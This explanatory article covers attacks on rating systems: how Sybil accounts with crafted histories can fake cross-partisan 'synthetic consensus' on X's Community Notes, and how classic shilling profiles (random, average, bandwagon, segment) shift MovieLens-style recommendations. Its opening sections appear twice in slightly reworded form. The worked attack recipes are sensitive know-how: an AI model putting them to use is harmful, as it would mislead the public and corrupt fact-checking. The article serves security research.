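# Faking Consensus in Recommender and Rating Systems: Attacks on What the Model Has Learned

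## What does a rating system learn, and how can that be attacked?

Recommender and rating systems use many people's ratings to decide what to show, such as which film to suggest, which product to list first, or which correction to attach to a misleading post. Most use past ratings to estimate each person's preferences or views and each item's characteristics, and these estimates affect how much a new rating counts. An attacker who understands how the system makes these estimates can submit ratings that cause it to overstate an item's popularity or indicate agreement where there is none.

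On Community Notes, the fact-checking feature of the social network X, volunteers called contributors write notes (short corrections or pieces of context for a post) and rate each other's notes. Suppose someone writes a badly sourced, slanted note, and one person uses ten accounts to rate it helpful. Five of the accounts have a history of approving notes that left-leaning contributors like, and the other five have a history of approving notes that right-leaning contributors like. Their shared approval looks like agreement across a political divide, so the note earns a high score. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), a team from Stanford and X's own Community Notes group, call this false agreement synthetic consensus in *Gaming Consensus*, their study of the scoring model that makes it possible.

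### Predicting ratings from other ratings

Collaborative filtering means predicting what a user will like from the ratings of many users. The program needs no description of the items at all. Take four invented viewers and three invented films, with ratings from 1 to 5:

| | *Star Siege* | *Village Wedding* | *The Long Train* | Viewer's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | +1 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 4 | +0.5 |
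| Carla | 1 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Dev | 2 | ? | 4 | −0.5 |
| Film's factor | +2 | −2 | 0 | |
| Film's intercept | 0 | 0 | +1 | |

Dev has not seen *Village Wedding*. The other three ratings of it average 2.7, but that average is a poor guide because Dev's taste is similar to Carla's and unlike Ana's. The oldest collaborative filters handled this by finding the users most similar to Dev and averaging their ratings.

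Matrix factorization instead predicts each rating from a few learned numbers for the user and a few for the item. In the table, every viewer and every film has one such number, called a factor, which places them on a hidden axis of taste. The prediction is a base level of 3, plus the film's intercept, plus the viewer's factor times the film's factor. For Dev and *Village Wedding*, that makes 3 + 0 + (−0.5 × −2) = 4. The same formula reproduces every other cell in the table.

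Nobody types the factors in. The program starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them, over and over, until the predictions fit the known ratings as closely as possible. Nor does anybody tell it that the axis runs from spaceships to weddings; the axis is whatever best accounts for the pattern of agreement and disagreement. (Real recommenders use more than one factor per user. The technique became famous through the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings.)

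Unlike the other films, *The Long Train* gets a 4 from all four viewers, whatever their taste. Its factor is therefore zero, and its appeal is captured entirely by the intercept, the part of a rating that factors do not explain. A film service only needs a good guess about Dev's rating, so it has little reason to separate the factor from the intercept, but that distinction is almost all that matters for Community Notes.

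Dev's factor comes only from Dev's ratings, so whoever chooses an account's ratings also chooses, within limits, where the model places that account. Shilling attacks exploit this by injecting fake user profiles into a collaborative filter to promote or demote an item.

### The model behind Community Notes

Twitter, as X was then called, began testing the feature in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. The first scoring rule was a supermajority vote in which a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Outside researchers soon observed that a coordinated group could abuse such a rule simply by supplying enough votes. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement that Twitter's researchers built, which uses matrix factorization, a technique from film recommendation, for a different purpose.

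A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, with "somewhat helpful" at 0.5 in the current system. The model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the global intercept, the general tendency of contributors to rate notes helpful.
- i_u is the user's intercept. A lenient rater has a high one and a harsh rater a low one.
- i_n is the note's intercept: how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and viewpoint account for. This number is the note's score.
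- f_u · f_n is the product of the user's factor and the note's factor. It is positive when both lie on the same side of the axis and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

Each factor is a single number, so there is only one axis. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it barely helped, reducing the typical error on ratings held back for testing from 0.076 to 0.073. X has kept to one axis since, and Selvam and colleagues report that it typically corresponds to political orientation. Contributors never state a party, so the program infers the axis from who agrees with whom. The axis's direction is arbitrary, because flipping the sign of every factor leaves all predictions unchanged, as Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*.

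To find the numbers, the program minimizes a total cost over all observed ratings:

sum of [ (r_un − r̂_un)² + λ_i (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f (f_u² + f_n²) ]

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The other two are penalties that grow as the model's numbers move away from zero. This method is called regularized least squares, and some penalty of this kind is necessary when data are thin. In the early Birdwatch data, half of all notes had four ratings or fewer, and without a penalty the model would fit the noise in those few ratings. Wojcik and colleagues set λ_i at 0.15 and λ_f at 0.03, so the penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors. They wanted few false positives, even if that meant missing some good notes, and the heavier penalty on intercepts pushes the model to explain as much as it can by viewpoint before attributing ratings to a note's general helpfulness.

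Selvam and colleagues describe scoring a note as drawing a straight line through its ratings, with every rater's numbers held fixed. Each rating is a point on a plot. The horizontal axis is the rater's viewpoint factor, and the vertical axis is the rating minus both μ and the rater's leniency. The slope of the line is the note's factor f_n, and its height where viewpoint is zero is the intercept i_n.

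Suppose the note has ten ratings, all "helpful", and take 0.17 for both μ and each rater's leniency, as Selvam and colleagues do. The formula then gives these scores:

| Who the ten raters are | i_n with λ_i = 0.15 | i_n if λ_i were only 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at factor +0.4 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Five at −0.4 and five at +0.4 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

X typically requires a score of 0.40 to show a note. With the current penalties, a note with ten approvals from one side scores below that threshold, while a note with ten approvals from two sides scores well above it. With equal penalties, both notes would pass. As the picture shows, when all the points sit at +0.4, a sloping line fits them about as well as a flat one, and the penalty on slope is smaller than the penalty on height. When the points sit at both ends, only a high, flat line fits.

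Extra volume does not rescue the one-sided note. In the formula as written, a thousand unanimous raters at +0.4 produce the same 0.34 as ten. X's production code scales the penalties somewhat differently, but there too the score would level off just under 0.37. (This is a toy calculation, and it leaves out everything X has added around the core model.)

It depends only on where the model has placed the raters, not on who they are. So the second row of the table describes ten sincere people from two camps and the ten accounts in the opening example equally well.

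The penalty holds a new rater's factor near zero until enough ratings accumulate, so the model treats new raters as politically neutral, as Goyal and colleagues explain. This keeps the estimates stable, but it gives influence to the accounts about which the system has the least information, because the model cannot attribute a neutral rater's approval to viewpoint and adds most of it to the note's intercept. Goyal and colleagues also object that once the model has subtracted viewpoint and leniency, it gives every rater roughly equal weight in judging the note, however careful they are.

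The 2022 algorithm ignored anyone with fewer than ten ratings when it first fitted the model. Before fitting it again, it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, as well as people who had written poorly received notes. These filters removed about half of all raters. But they check whether an account tends to agree with the outcome, and accounts that don't belong to independent people can pass that check.

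### Bridging and where it is in use

Bridging means ranking by support from people who usually disagree, rather than by total support. In Community Notes, the public sees a note under the post if its intercept i_n exceeds the Helpful threshold τ, typically 0.40. In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept of −0.08 or lower was labeled "not helpful", and notes in between waited for more ratings. Most notes wait indefinitely. Selvam and colleagues count about 145,000 notes with Helpful status among the 1.85 million in X's public data at the end of January 2025, or 7.9%, although nearly 60% of all individual ratings were "helpful".

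There is decent evidence that the method picks better notes than a plain vote. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing some a misleading tweet alone and others the same tweet with a note. Notes chosen by matrix factorization made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the supermajority rule. Republicans rated the matrix factorization notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the supermajority notes, and Democrats about 3. A larger survey in April 2022 found a reduction in agreement of about 26%, so the first figure may overstate the effect. Both surveys used notes rated by ordinary contributors, so they didn't test how the method handles attempts to push a note through.

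Four large companies now run systems of this kind, and they differ a good deal in what they make public. X publishes its code and, after a 48-hour delay, its rating data, so anyone can rerun the scoring.

Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and move to notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to its Oversight Board. Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) says the rating system would initially be based on X's open-source algorithm, with changes to follow. The original algorithm is therefore public, but Meta's version may have changed since. Meta's help page *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, says the system looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree, relies only on their rating history,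 and counts a contributor's ratings only after they have submitted ten. The page also says Meta is still working out how best to share information about the system. Meta is testing the feature in sixteen Latin American countries.

TikTok calls its version Footnotes. *Testing a new feature to enhance content on TikTok* (Presser, 2025) described a "bridge-based ranking system" inspired by the open-source one but gave no formula. By July 2025, nearly 80,000 US users had qualified to contribute (TikTok, 2025). YouTube's *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos* announced a pilot with a "bridging-based algorithm". Paid or contracted reviewers from outside the user base would rate notes at first, and contributors would rate them later.

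## What does a rating system learn, and how can that be attacked?

Recommender and rating systems use many people's ratings to decide what to show, such as which film to suggest, which product to list first, or which correction to attach to a misleading post. Most use past ratings to estimate each person's tastes or opinions and each item's characteristics, and the weight of a new rating depends on those estimates. An attacker who understands how the system makes these estimates can submit ratings that produce a false result, such as popularity that an item does not have or agreement that nobody reached.

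On Community Notes, the fact-checking feature of the social network X, volunteers called contributors write notes (short corrections or context for a post) and rate one another's notes. Suppose one person runs ten contributor accounts and uses them all to rate a badly sourced, slanted note as helpful. Five of the accounts have a history of approving notes that left-leaning contributors like, and the other five have a history of approving notes that right-leaning contributors like. The accounts appear to belong to people who usually disagree, so their shared approval looks like agreement across a political divide, and the note earns a high score. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), a team from Stanford and X's Community Notes group, call this synthetic consensus in *Gaming Consensus*, their study of the scoring model that makes it possible.

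### Predicting ratings from other ratings

Collaborative filtering means predicting what a user will like from the ratings of many users. The program needs no description of the items at all. Take four invented viewers and three invented films, with ratings from 1 to 5:

| | *Star Siege* | *Village Wedding* | *The Long Train* | Viewer's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | +1 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 4 | +0.5 |
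| Carla | 1 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Dev | 2 | ? | 4 | −0.5 |
| Film's factor | +2 | −2 | 0 | |
| Film's intercept | 0 | 0 | +1 | |

Dev has not seen *Village Wedding*. The other three ratings of it average 2.7, which is a poor guide because Dev's taste is similar to Carla's and unlike Ana's. One kind of collaborative filter instead finds the users most similar to Dev and averages their ratings.

Matrix factorization instead models each rating using a few learned numbers for the user and a few for the item. In the table, each viewer and each film has one such number, called a factor, which gives their position on a hidden axis of taste. The predicted rating is a base level of 3, plus the film's intercept, plus the viewer's factor times the film's factor. For Dev and *Village Wedding*, the prediction is 3 + 0 + (−0.5 × −2) = 4. The same formula reproduces every other cell.

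Nobody types the factors in. The program starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them, over and over, until the predictions fit the known ratings as closely as possible. Nor does anybody tell it that the axis runs from spaceships to weddings; the axis is whatever best accounts for the pattern of agreement and disagreement. (Real recommenders usually use more than one factor per user. The technique became famous through the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings.)

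All four viewers give *The Long Train* a 4, whatever their taste, so its factor is zero and the intercept, the part of a rating that factors do not explain, accounts for all of its appeal. A film service has little reason to distinguish between the two numbers, since it only needs a good guess at Dev's rating, but Community Notes depends on the distinction.

The model computes Dev's factor in the table from Dev's ratings alone. Whoever chooses an account's ratings can therefore choose, within limits, where the model places that account. Shilling attacks exploit this by injecting fake user profiles into a collaborative filter to promote or demote an item.

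### The model behind Community Notes

Twitter, as X was then called, began testing the feature in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Under an early scoring rule, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Outside researchers observed that a coordinated group could abuse such a rule by supplying enough ratings. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the replacement that Twitter's researchers built. It borrows matrix factorization from film recommendation but uses it for a different purpose.

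A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, with "somewhat helpful" at 0.5 in the current system. The model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the global intercept, the general tendency of contributors to rate notes helpful.
- i_u is the user's intercept. A lenient rater has a high one and a harsh rater a low one.
- i_n is the note's intercept: how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and viewpoint account for. This number is the note's score.
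- f_u · f_n is the product of the user's factor and the note's factor. It is positive when both lie on the same side of the axis and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

Each factor is a single number, so there is only one axis. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second axis barely helped, reducing the typical error on ratings held back for testing from 0.076 to 0.073. X still uses one axis in production, and Selvam and colleagues report that it typically corresponds to political orientation. The model takes no party labels as input and infers the axis from who agrees with whom. The axis's direction is arbitrary. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that flipping the sign of every factor leaves all predictions unchanged.

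To find the numbers, the program minimizes a total cost over all observed ratings:

sum of [ (r_un − r̂_un)² + λ_i (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f (f_u² + f_n²) ]

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The other two are penalties that grow as the model's parameters move away from zero. Statisticians call this regularized least squares, and some penalty of this kind is hard to avoid when data are sparse. The median note in the early Birdwatch data had four ratings, and without a penalty the model would fit the noise in those four. Wojcik and colleagues set λ_i at 0.15 and λ_f at 0.03, which penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors. They wanted few false positives, even if that meant missing some good notes, and the heavier penalty on intercepts pushes the model to explain as much as it can by viewpoint before it attributes ratings to a note's general helpfulness.

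Selvam and colleagues describe scoring a note as fitting a straight line to its ratings, with every rater's factor and leniency held fixed. Each rating is a point whose horizontal position is the rater's viewpoint factor and whose vertical position is the rating minus both μ and the rater's leniency. The line's slope is the note's factor f_n, and its height where the viewpoint factor is zero is the note's intercept i_n.

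Suppose the note has ten ratings, all "helpful", and take 0.17 for both μ and each rater's leniency, as Selvam and colleagues do. The formula then gives these scores:

| Who the ten raters are | i_n with λ_i = 0.15 | i_n if λ_i were only 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at factor +0.4 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Five at −0.4 and five at +0.4 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

X typically requires a score of 0.40 to show a note. With the current penalties, ten approvals from one side fall short of that threshold, while ten from two sides easily exceed it. With equal penalties, both notes would pass. The figure shows why. When all the points sit at +0.4, a sloping line fits them about as well as a flat one, and slope is penalized less than height. When the points sit at both ends, only a high, flat line fits.

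Extra volume does not rescue the one-sided note. In the formula as written, a thousand unanimous raters at +0.4 produce the same 0.34 as ten. X's production code scales the penalties somewhat differently, but there too the score would level off just under 0.37. (This is a toy calculation, and it leaves out everything X has added around the core model.)

It depends only on where the model has placed the raters, not on who they are. The second row of the table fits ten sincere people from two camps and the ten accounts in the opening example equally well.

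The penalty holds a new rater's factor near zero until enough ratings accumulate, so the model treats new raters as politically neutral, as Goyal and colleagues explain. This default keeps the estimates stable, but it also gives influence to the accounts about which the system has the least information. Viewpoint cannot explain a neutral rater's approval, so the approval goes largely into the note's intercept. Goyal and colleagues also object that, after subtracting viewpoint and leniency, the model gives careful and careless raters roughly equal weight in judging the note.

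The 2022 algorithm filtered its raters. It ignored anyone with fewer than ten ratings and fitted the model twice. Between fits, it dropped authors of poorly received notes and raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. These filters removed about half of all raters. But they check whether an account tends to agree with the outcome, and an account can do that without belonging to an independent person.

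### Bridging and the platforms that use it

Bridging means ranking by support from people who usually disagree, rather than by total support. Community Notes does this by comparing a note's intercept i_n with the Helpful threshold τ, typically 0.40. If the intercept is above τ, the public sees the note under the post. In the 2022 version, notes with an intercept of −0.08 or lower were labeled "not helpful", and everything in between waited for more ratings. Most notes never leave this middle group. Selvam and colleagues count about 145,000 notes with Helpful status among the 1.85 million in X's public data at the end of January 2025, or 7.9%, although nearly 60% of all individual ratings were "helpful".

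Decent evidence suggests that the method picks better notes than a plain vote. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing some a misleading tweet alone and others the tweet with a note. Notes chosen by matrix factorization made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the supermajority rule. Republicans found the bridged notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the baseline notes, and Democrats about 3. A larger wave in April 2022 found a reduction in agreement of about 26%, so the 41% figure may overstate the algorithm's effect. Neither survey tested how well the method works when someone is trying to manipulate it into selecting a particular note.

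Four large companies now have systems of this kind, and they differ considerably in what they have made public. X publishes its code and, after a 48-hour delay, its rating data, so anyone can rerun the scoring.

Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and move to notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to its Oversight Board. In *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025), Meta said it would initially base its rating system on X's open-source algorithm, which it planned to improve. Outsiders therefore know which algorithm Meta started from, but not necessarily its current form. Meta's help page, *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, explains that the system looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree, that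 it relies only on their rating history, and that a contributor must submit ten ratings before any of them count. Meta also says there that it is still working out how best to share information about the system.

TikTok calls its version Footnotes. In *Testing a new feature to enhance content on TikTok*, Presser (2025) described a "bridge-based ranking system" inspired by the open-source one but gave no formula. By July 2025, nearly 80,000 US users had qualified to contribute (TikTok, 2025). YouTube's *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos* announced a pilot with a "bridging-based algorithm", in which third-party evaluators would rate the notes first and contributors would rate them later. Selvam and colleagues know of only one publicly disclosed bridging algorithm in use for fact-checking, the one X and Meta share.

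### Valid ratings, false agreement

Someone who wants a note to appear could look for a software bug, such as a form that accepts two ratings from one account or a server that lets a stranger edit the database. Exploiting the bug makes the program do something its designers never intended, and fixing the bug ends the attack.

An attacker can stuff votes without finding a bug, by having many accounts press the same button. This works wherever the score is a total or an average. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Asterisk's interview with the designers, one of them explains that simply adding up votes was never an option for a system with open data and an open algorithm. Bridging makes this attack less effective because accounts that behave alike end up at the same place on the axis. If that place is well away from the center, their support changes the slope of the line, and the score stops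 rising.

By contrast, the ten accounts in the opening example submit ratings that are each valid taken alone, with one account giving one note one of the answers on the form. The deception lies in the pattern, because the accounts first acquire different factors and only then agree on the target. Selvam and colleagues stress that the attack uses a fundamental property of the algorithm, that rating history determines a user's factor, rather than a security hole or coding error. It would therefore still work against a bug-free implementation of the published formula. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, so they have little reason to invent a weakness of this sort.

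X also can't just remove the property, because bridging depends on using rating history to identify who usually disagrees with whom. Defenders have to use other evidence or limit whose ratings count, and X has added safeguards around the core model that do so.

Machine-learning researchers would file all this under data poisoning, which means changing what a model learns by adding or altering its training data. In most software the people who train a model and the people who use it are different. Here every rating is both a vote and a piece of training data. ("Valid" means only that the software accepts the rating. X's rules forbid coordinated manipulation, and X may suspend accounts for it.)

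### Describing the attacker

A claim that a system is "vulnerable" means little unless it specifies what the attacker wants, sees and can do. Security researchers call this specification a threat model.

An attacker's goal depends on the system. In a shop or a film service, an attacker typically wants to promote one item, demote a rival's item, or spoil the recommendations in general. On Community Notes, an attacker wants to lift a chosen note's intercept above τ or pull a sound note's intercept below it. A film service makes a separate prediction for each viewer, but a note's intercept is one score for everybody, so a successful attack changes what the whole public sees. Selvam and colleagues add that a stock of well-placed accounts matters more to an attacker than any single note, because the accounts could be used on many notes.

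An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the model and its data are visible, to black-box, where neither is. X is unusually close to white-box. It does not publish the factors directly, but anyone can reconstruct them by running the published code on the published ratings. Because of the 48-hour delay, an attacker has to forecast the factors for the newest notes. Netflix and Amazon are closer to black-box. Against systems like theirs, an attacker may train a surrogate model to stand in for the one outsiders cannot inspect. TikTok and Google have withheld the formula but announced the principle, so an attacker already knows that approval from one side will not be enough.

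An attack also depends on the number of accounts, which Selvam and colleagues write as k. Every attack in this family uses Sybil accounts, which one party controls and presents as independent people. X and Meta both require an account to be at least six months old. X also requires a verified phone number, while Meta accepts either that or two-factor authentication. These requirements add effort to each account without proving that two accounts belong to two people. An attack that needs ten accounts is therefore much easier to carry out than one that needs ten thousand.

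Permitted actions come last. On Community Notes, an attacker can rate notes and coordinate ratings across accounts, but cannot change other people's ratings or the code. Much of the older research on recommenders assumes an attacker who can insert a complete fake profile at once, with ratings for any items in the catalog. On Community Notes the useful targets are new notes, because X locks a note's status after two weeks. The most important permission is that contributors can choose which notes to rate, which is how all ten accounts could rate the same weak note. If X had picked that note's raters at random from all contributors, few of the ten, and probably none, would have been able to rate it.

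## How do shilling attacks work?

*Promoting Recommendations* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2002) described an attack on collaborative filtering, and shilling has been an active research topic since then, according to *Robust Collaborative Recommendation* (Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley, 2011). In a longer analysis, O'Mahony and three coauthors divided a recommender's robustness into accuracy (how good its recommendations remain when some ratings are false) and stability (how far false ratings move its predictions). They made fake profiles by copying real users' profiles and adding a high rating for one item. These profiles were enough to prove the algorithm unstable, but an attacker would need the ratings database to copy real profiles, as *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) points out.

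Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, asked how much damage someone could do with public information alone. They belonged to the University of Minnesota group that runs MovieLens, a film recommender, and one long-term user of the site was convinced that people often shilled new films there. (They looked hard for signs of it and found none.)

### The parts of a fake profile

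Researchers call an attempt to promote an item a push attack and an attempt to demote one a nuke attack. In either case a fake profile is a row of ratings like any other user's, and it has up to four parts:

- The target item gets the highest possible rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack.
- Selected items are a few items the attacker picks on purpose, to tie the profile or the target to a particular audience.
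- Filler items are usually picked at random, and their ratings make the profile comparable with real ones.
- Unrated items are the rest of the catalog.

The last three parts may look like padding, but an account that gives the target five stars and rates nothing else has no effect on a recommender that looks for similar users. It shares no ratings with anybody, so the program has no way to find it similar to anybody. The four classic attacks differ in how they fill the selected and filler slots:

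| Push attack | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random ratings around the average for the whole site | That average and the usual spread |
| Average | None | Ratings around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few bestsellers, all at the top rating | Random ratings, as in the random attack | Which items are popular |
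| Segment | A few items that one audience loves, all at the top rating | The lowest rating | What that audience likes |

Lam and Riedl introduced the random and average attacks in the form later researchers used. For the random attack, they drew ratings from a bell curve with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1, which matches MovieLens ratings as a whole. The average attack requires knowing each item's average rating, but many sites display this, as MovieLens did for its films.

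*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) proposed the bandwagon and segment attacks. In a bandwagon attack, the fake profiles include a few bestsellers, which anyone can find on a bestseller list. Because these books collect a large share of all ratings, the fake profiles overlap with those of almost all users. A segment attack targets a narrower group. For example, the author of a children's fantasy novel would rather reach readers of Harry Potter than readers of gardening books, and can learn which books Harry Potter readers like without access to the site's data.

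The knowledge an attack needs also depends on the number of fillers. Lam and Riedl's fake users rated every film in the system, because the recommender reduced the similarity between two users who had rated few of the same films. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2006) that an average attack can succeed with a small set of fillers, whereas a random attack usually needs a rating for every item.

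Nuke attacks can use the same templates with the target's rating reversed. The textbook slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* also describe two variants that exist only for demotion. A reverse bandwagon attack gives low ratings to the target and to items that many people already dislike. A love/hate attack gives the target the lowest rating and every filler the highest. This attack requires almost no knowledge and works well for demoting an item, but it does not work well when reversed to promote one.

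### One prediction, before and after

Take a user-based recommender, which predicts Emma's rating of a film from the ratings of people who resemble her. All the viewers below are invented, and the last two rows are fake profiles from an average attack. (The averages of films A to D among the six honest viewers are 3.7, 3.7, 2.5 and 2.2.)

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Target film | Similarity to Emma |
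|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | |
| Finn | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Greta | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Jonas | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Hugo | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Iris | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | −1.00 |
| Fake 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Fake 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.90 |

The last column is the Pearson correlation between each viewer v and Emma, u, over the films i that both have rated:

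sim(u, v) = Σ (r_ui − r̄_u)(r_vi − r̄_v) / √[ Σ (r_ui − r̄_u)² × Σ (r_vi − r̄_v)² ]

Here r_ui is user u's rating of film i, and r̄_u is user u's average rating. To keep the arithmetic short, we calculate averages from films A to D only, so everyone's average is 3. Emma's ratings then differ from her average by 2, 1, −1 and −2, and Finn's differ from his by 1, 2, −1 and −2. Multiplying the two differences for each film and adding the results gives 9. The denominator is 10, so the similarity is 0.90.

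The recommender keeps the most similar viewers (three here, 20 in Lam and Riedl's experiments) and starts from Emma's own average. It then adds the neighbors' opinions of the target, weighted by similarity:

p_ui = r̄_u + Σ sim(u, v)(r_vi − r̄_v) / Σ |sim(u, v)|

Without the fakes, the neighbors are Finn, Greta and Jonas. Emma's predicted rating is

3 + (0.90 × −1 + 0.89 × −1 + 0.67 × 0) / (0.90 + 0.89 + 0.67) = 2.27

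With the fakes, Greta and Jonas drop out of the top three:

3 + (0.95 × 2 + 0.90 × 2 + 0.90 × −1) / (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.90) = 4.02

The recommender now predicts that Emma will like a film she would probably dislike. The film's plain average has risen much less, from 3.0 to 3.6. The two fakes have more influence on Emma's prediction than two votes out of seven would give them, because the recommender has included them among the users whose ratings it uses to predict hers.

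Iris also gave the target a 5, but her rating had no effect on Emma's prediction because their tastes are opposite. The recommender would also have ignored Fake 1's 5 if Fake 1 had rated films A to D at random, say 3, 4, 5 and 4, because its similarity to Emma would have been −0.67. So even this crude attack depends on the similarity that the system computes from past ratings. The average attack does well because film averages reflect the tastes most viewers share, so the fake profile is fairly similar to anyone with ordinary tastes. Both fakes would have negative similarity to a viewer with Iris's tastes, and that viewer's prediction wouldn't change.

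### Testing the attacks on MovieLens data

Researchers mostly report two numbers. Prediction shift is the predicted rating after the attack minus the predicted rating before it, averaged over users and target items; for Emma alone it is 4.02 − 2.27 = 1.75. Hit ratio is the share of users whose top N recommendations include the pushed item. A large shift may not produce any hits, because a film raised from 2 to 3 still ranks below hundreds of better-rated films. But the same rise from 4 to 5 may put it at the top of the list.

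Lam and Riedl used 999,799 MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They picked 22 target films, from an unreleased one with no ratings to a hit with 2,654, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. Even 100 fakes amount to only 1.3% of the user base. They tested the user-based method and an item-based alternative, which compares films instead of people. The push attacks produced these average prediction shifts, in points on the five-point scale:

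| Fake users | User-based, random | User-based, average | Item-based, random | Item-based, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

Against the user-based method, 25 fake accounts from the average attack, which requires knowing each film's average rating, did better than 100 from the random attack, which doesn't.

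For recommendations, Lam and Riedl used a measure similar to the hit ratio. They counted how many of the 22 target films appeared in a typical user's top 40, because the median search on MovieLens ended within the first 40 titles. Under the user-based method, the count was 0.57 before the attack. Adding 100 average-attack fake profiles raised it by 1,918%, to roughly 11.5, so pushed films made up more than a quarter of the list. Under the item-based method, the count started at 0.24 and stayed below 1 in every push attack. Nuke attacks with 100 average-attack fake profiles cut the targets' appearances by 75% under the user-based method and 71% under the item-based method.

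The attacks barely changed overall accuracy. The mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, never rose by more than 0.023. This is expected when an attack distorts 22 films out of 3,404, but an operator watching this usual measure of quality could miss a successful attack.

Increasing the number of neighbors from 20 to 500 hardly changed the results when Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments, and it made the user-based method slightly easier to attack. They were testing a reviewer's suggestion that the method was weak only because fakes can easily displace real users among just 20 neighbors.

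New and obscure films were the easiest to push into user-based recommendations. This is a problem for operators because sellers gain most from promoting a product when it is new and has few honest ratings to offset the false ones. Lam and Riedl suggested giving new items initial ratings from critics or trusted volunteers, and they advised operators to prefer the item-based method.

### Why comparing items helped, and why the segment attack got through

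An item-based recommender predicts Emma's rating of the target from her own ratings of similar films. Two films i and j count as similar if the same people rate both above their personal average, or both below it. The usual formula is the adjusted cosine:

sim(i, j) = Σ (r_ui − r̄_u)(r_uj − r̄_u) / √[ Σ (r_ui − r̄_u)² × Σ (r_uj − r̄_u)² ]

The sums run over users this time. The prediction is a weighted average of Emma's own ratings of the films with positive similarity to the target. The fake users' five-star ratings don't go into that average, so the attacker can change only which of Emma's ratings count and by how much.

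The attacker also has less control over a film's ratings than over a user's. Burke and colleagues explain that an attacker can write an entire user profile but can only add ratings to an item's profile, where all the honest ratings remain.

In the table above, the target initially has a similarity of 0.50 to film C and 0.79 to film D. Emma gave those films a 2 and a 1, so her predicted rating for the target is 1.39. The two fake profiles that worked so well before now lower that prediction. They rate the target high and films C and D low, which removes the similarity to C and leaves D as the only neighbor, so the prediction falls to 1. In an example from Burke and colleagues, a profile attack designed for the user-based method also made an item-based recommendation less likely.

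The attacker now replaces those profiles with two segment-attack profiles aimed at people who like films A and B. Each gives A, B and the target a 5, and C and D a 1. Each profile therefore adds a large positive product to the target's similarity with A and with B, and a large negative product to its similarity with C and with D. The target's only neighbors are now A (0.06) and B (0.26), which Emma rated 5 and 4, so her predicted rating becomes 4.2. The filler films, C and D, get low ratings because this makes the target less similar to films outside the segment.

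The same fakes would lower the prediction for a new viewer with Iris's tastes from 4.6 to 1.8. Lam and Riedl had seen this kind of reversal in small examples, where promoting a film to some users demoted it for others. They suggested it as a possible reason why a random nuke attack on the item-based method had unexpectedly made the target films appear in top-40 lists more often. The reversal does little harm to a seller targeting a particular audience, because the people who stop seeing the film were unlikely to want it.

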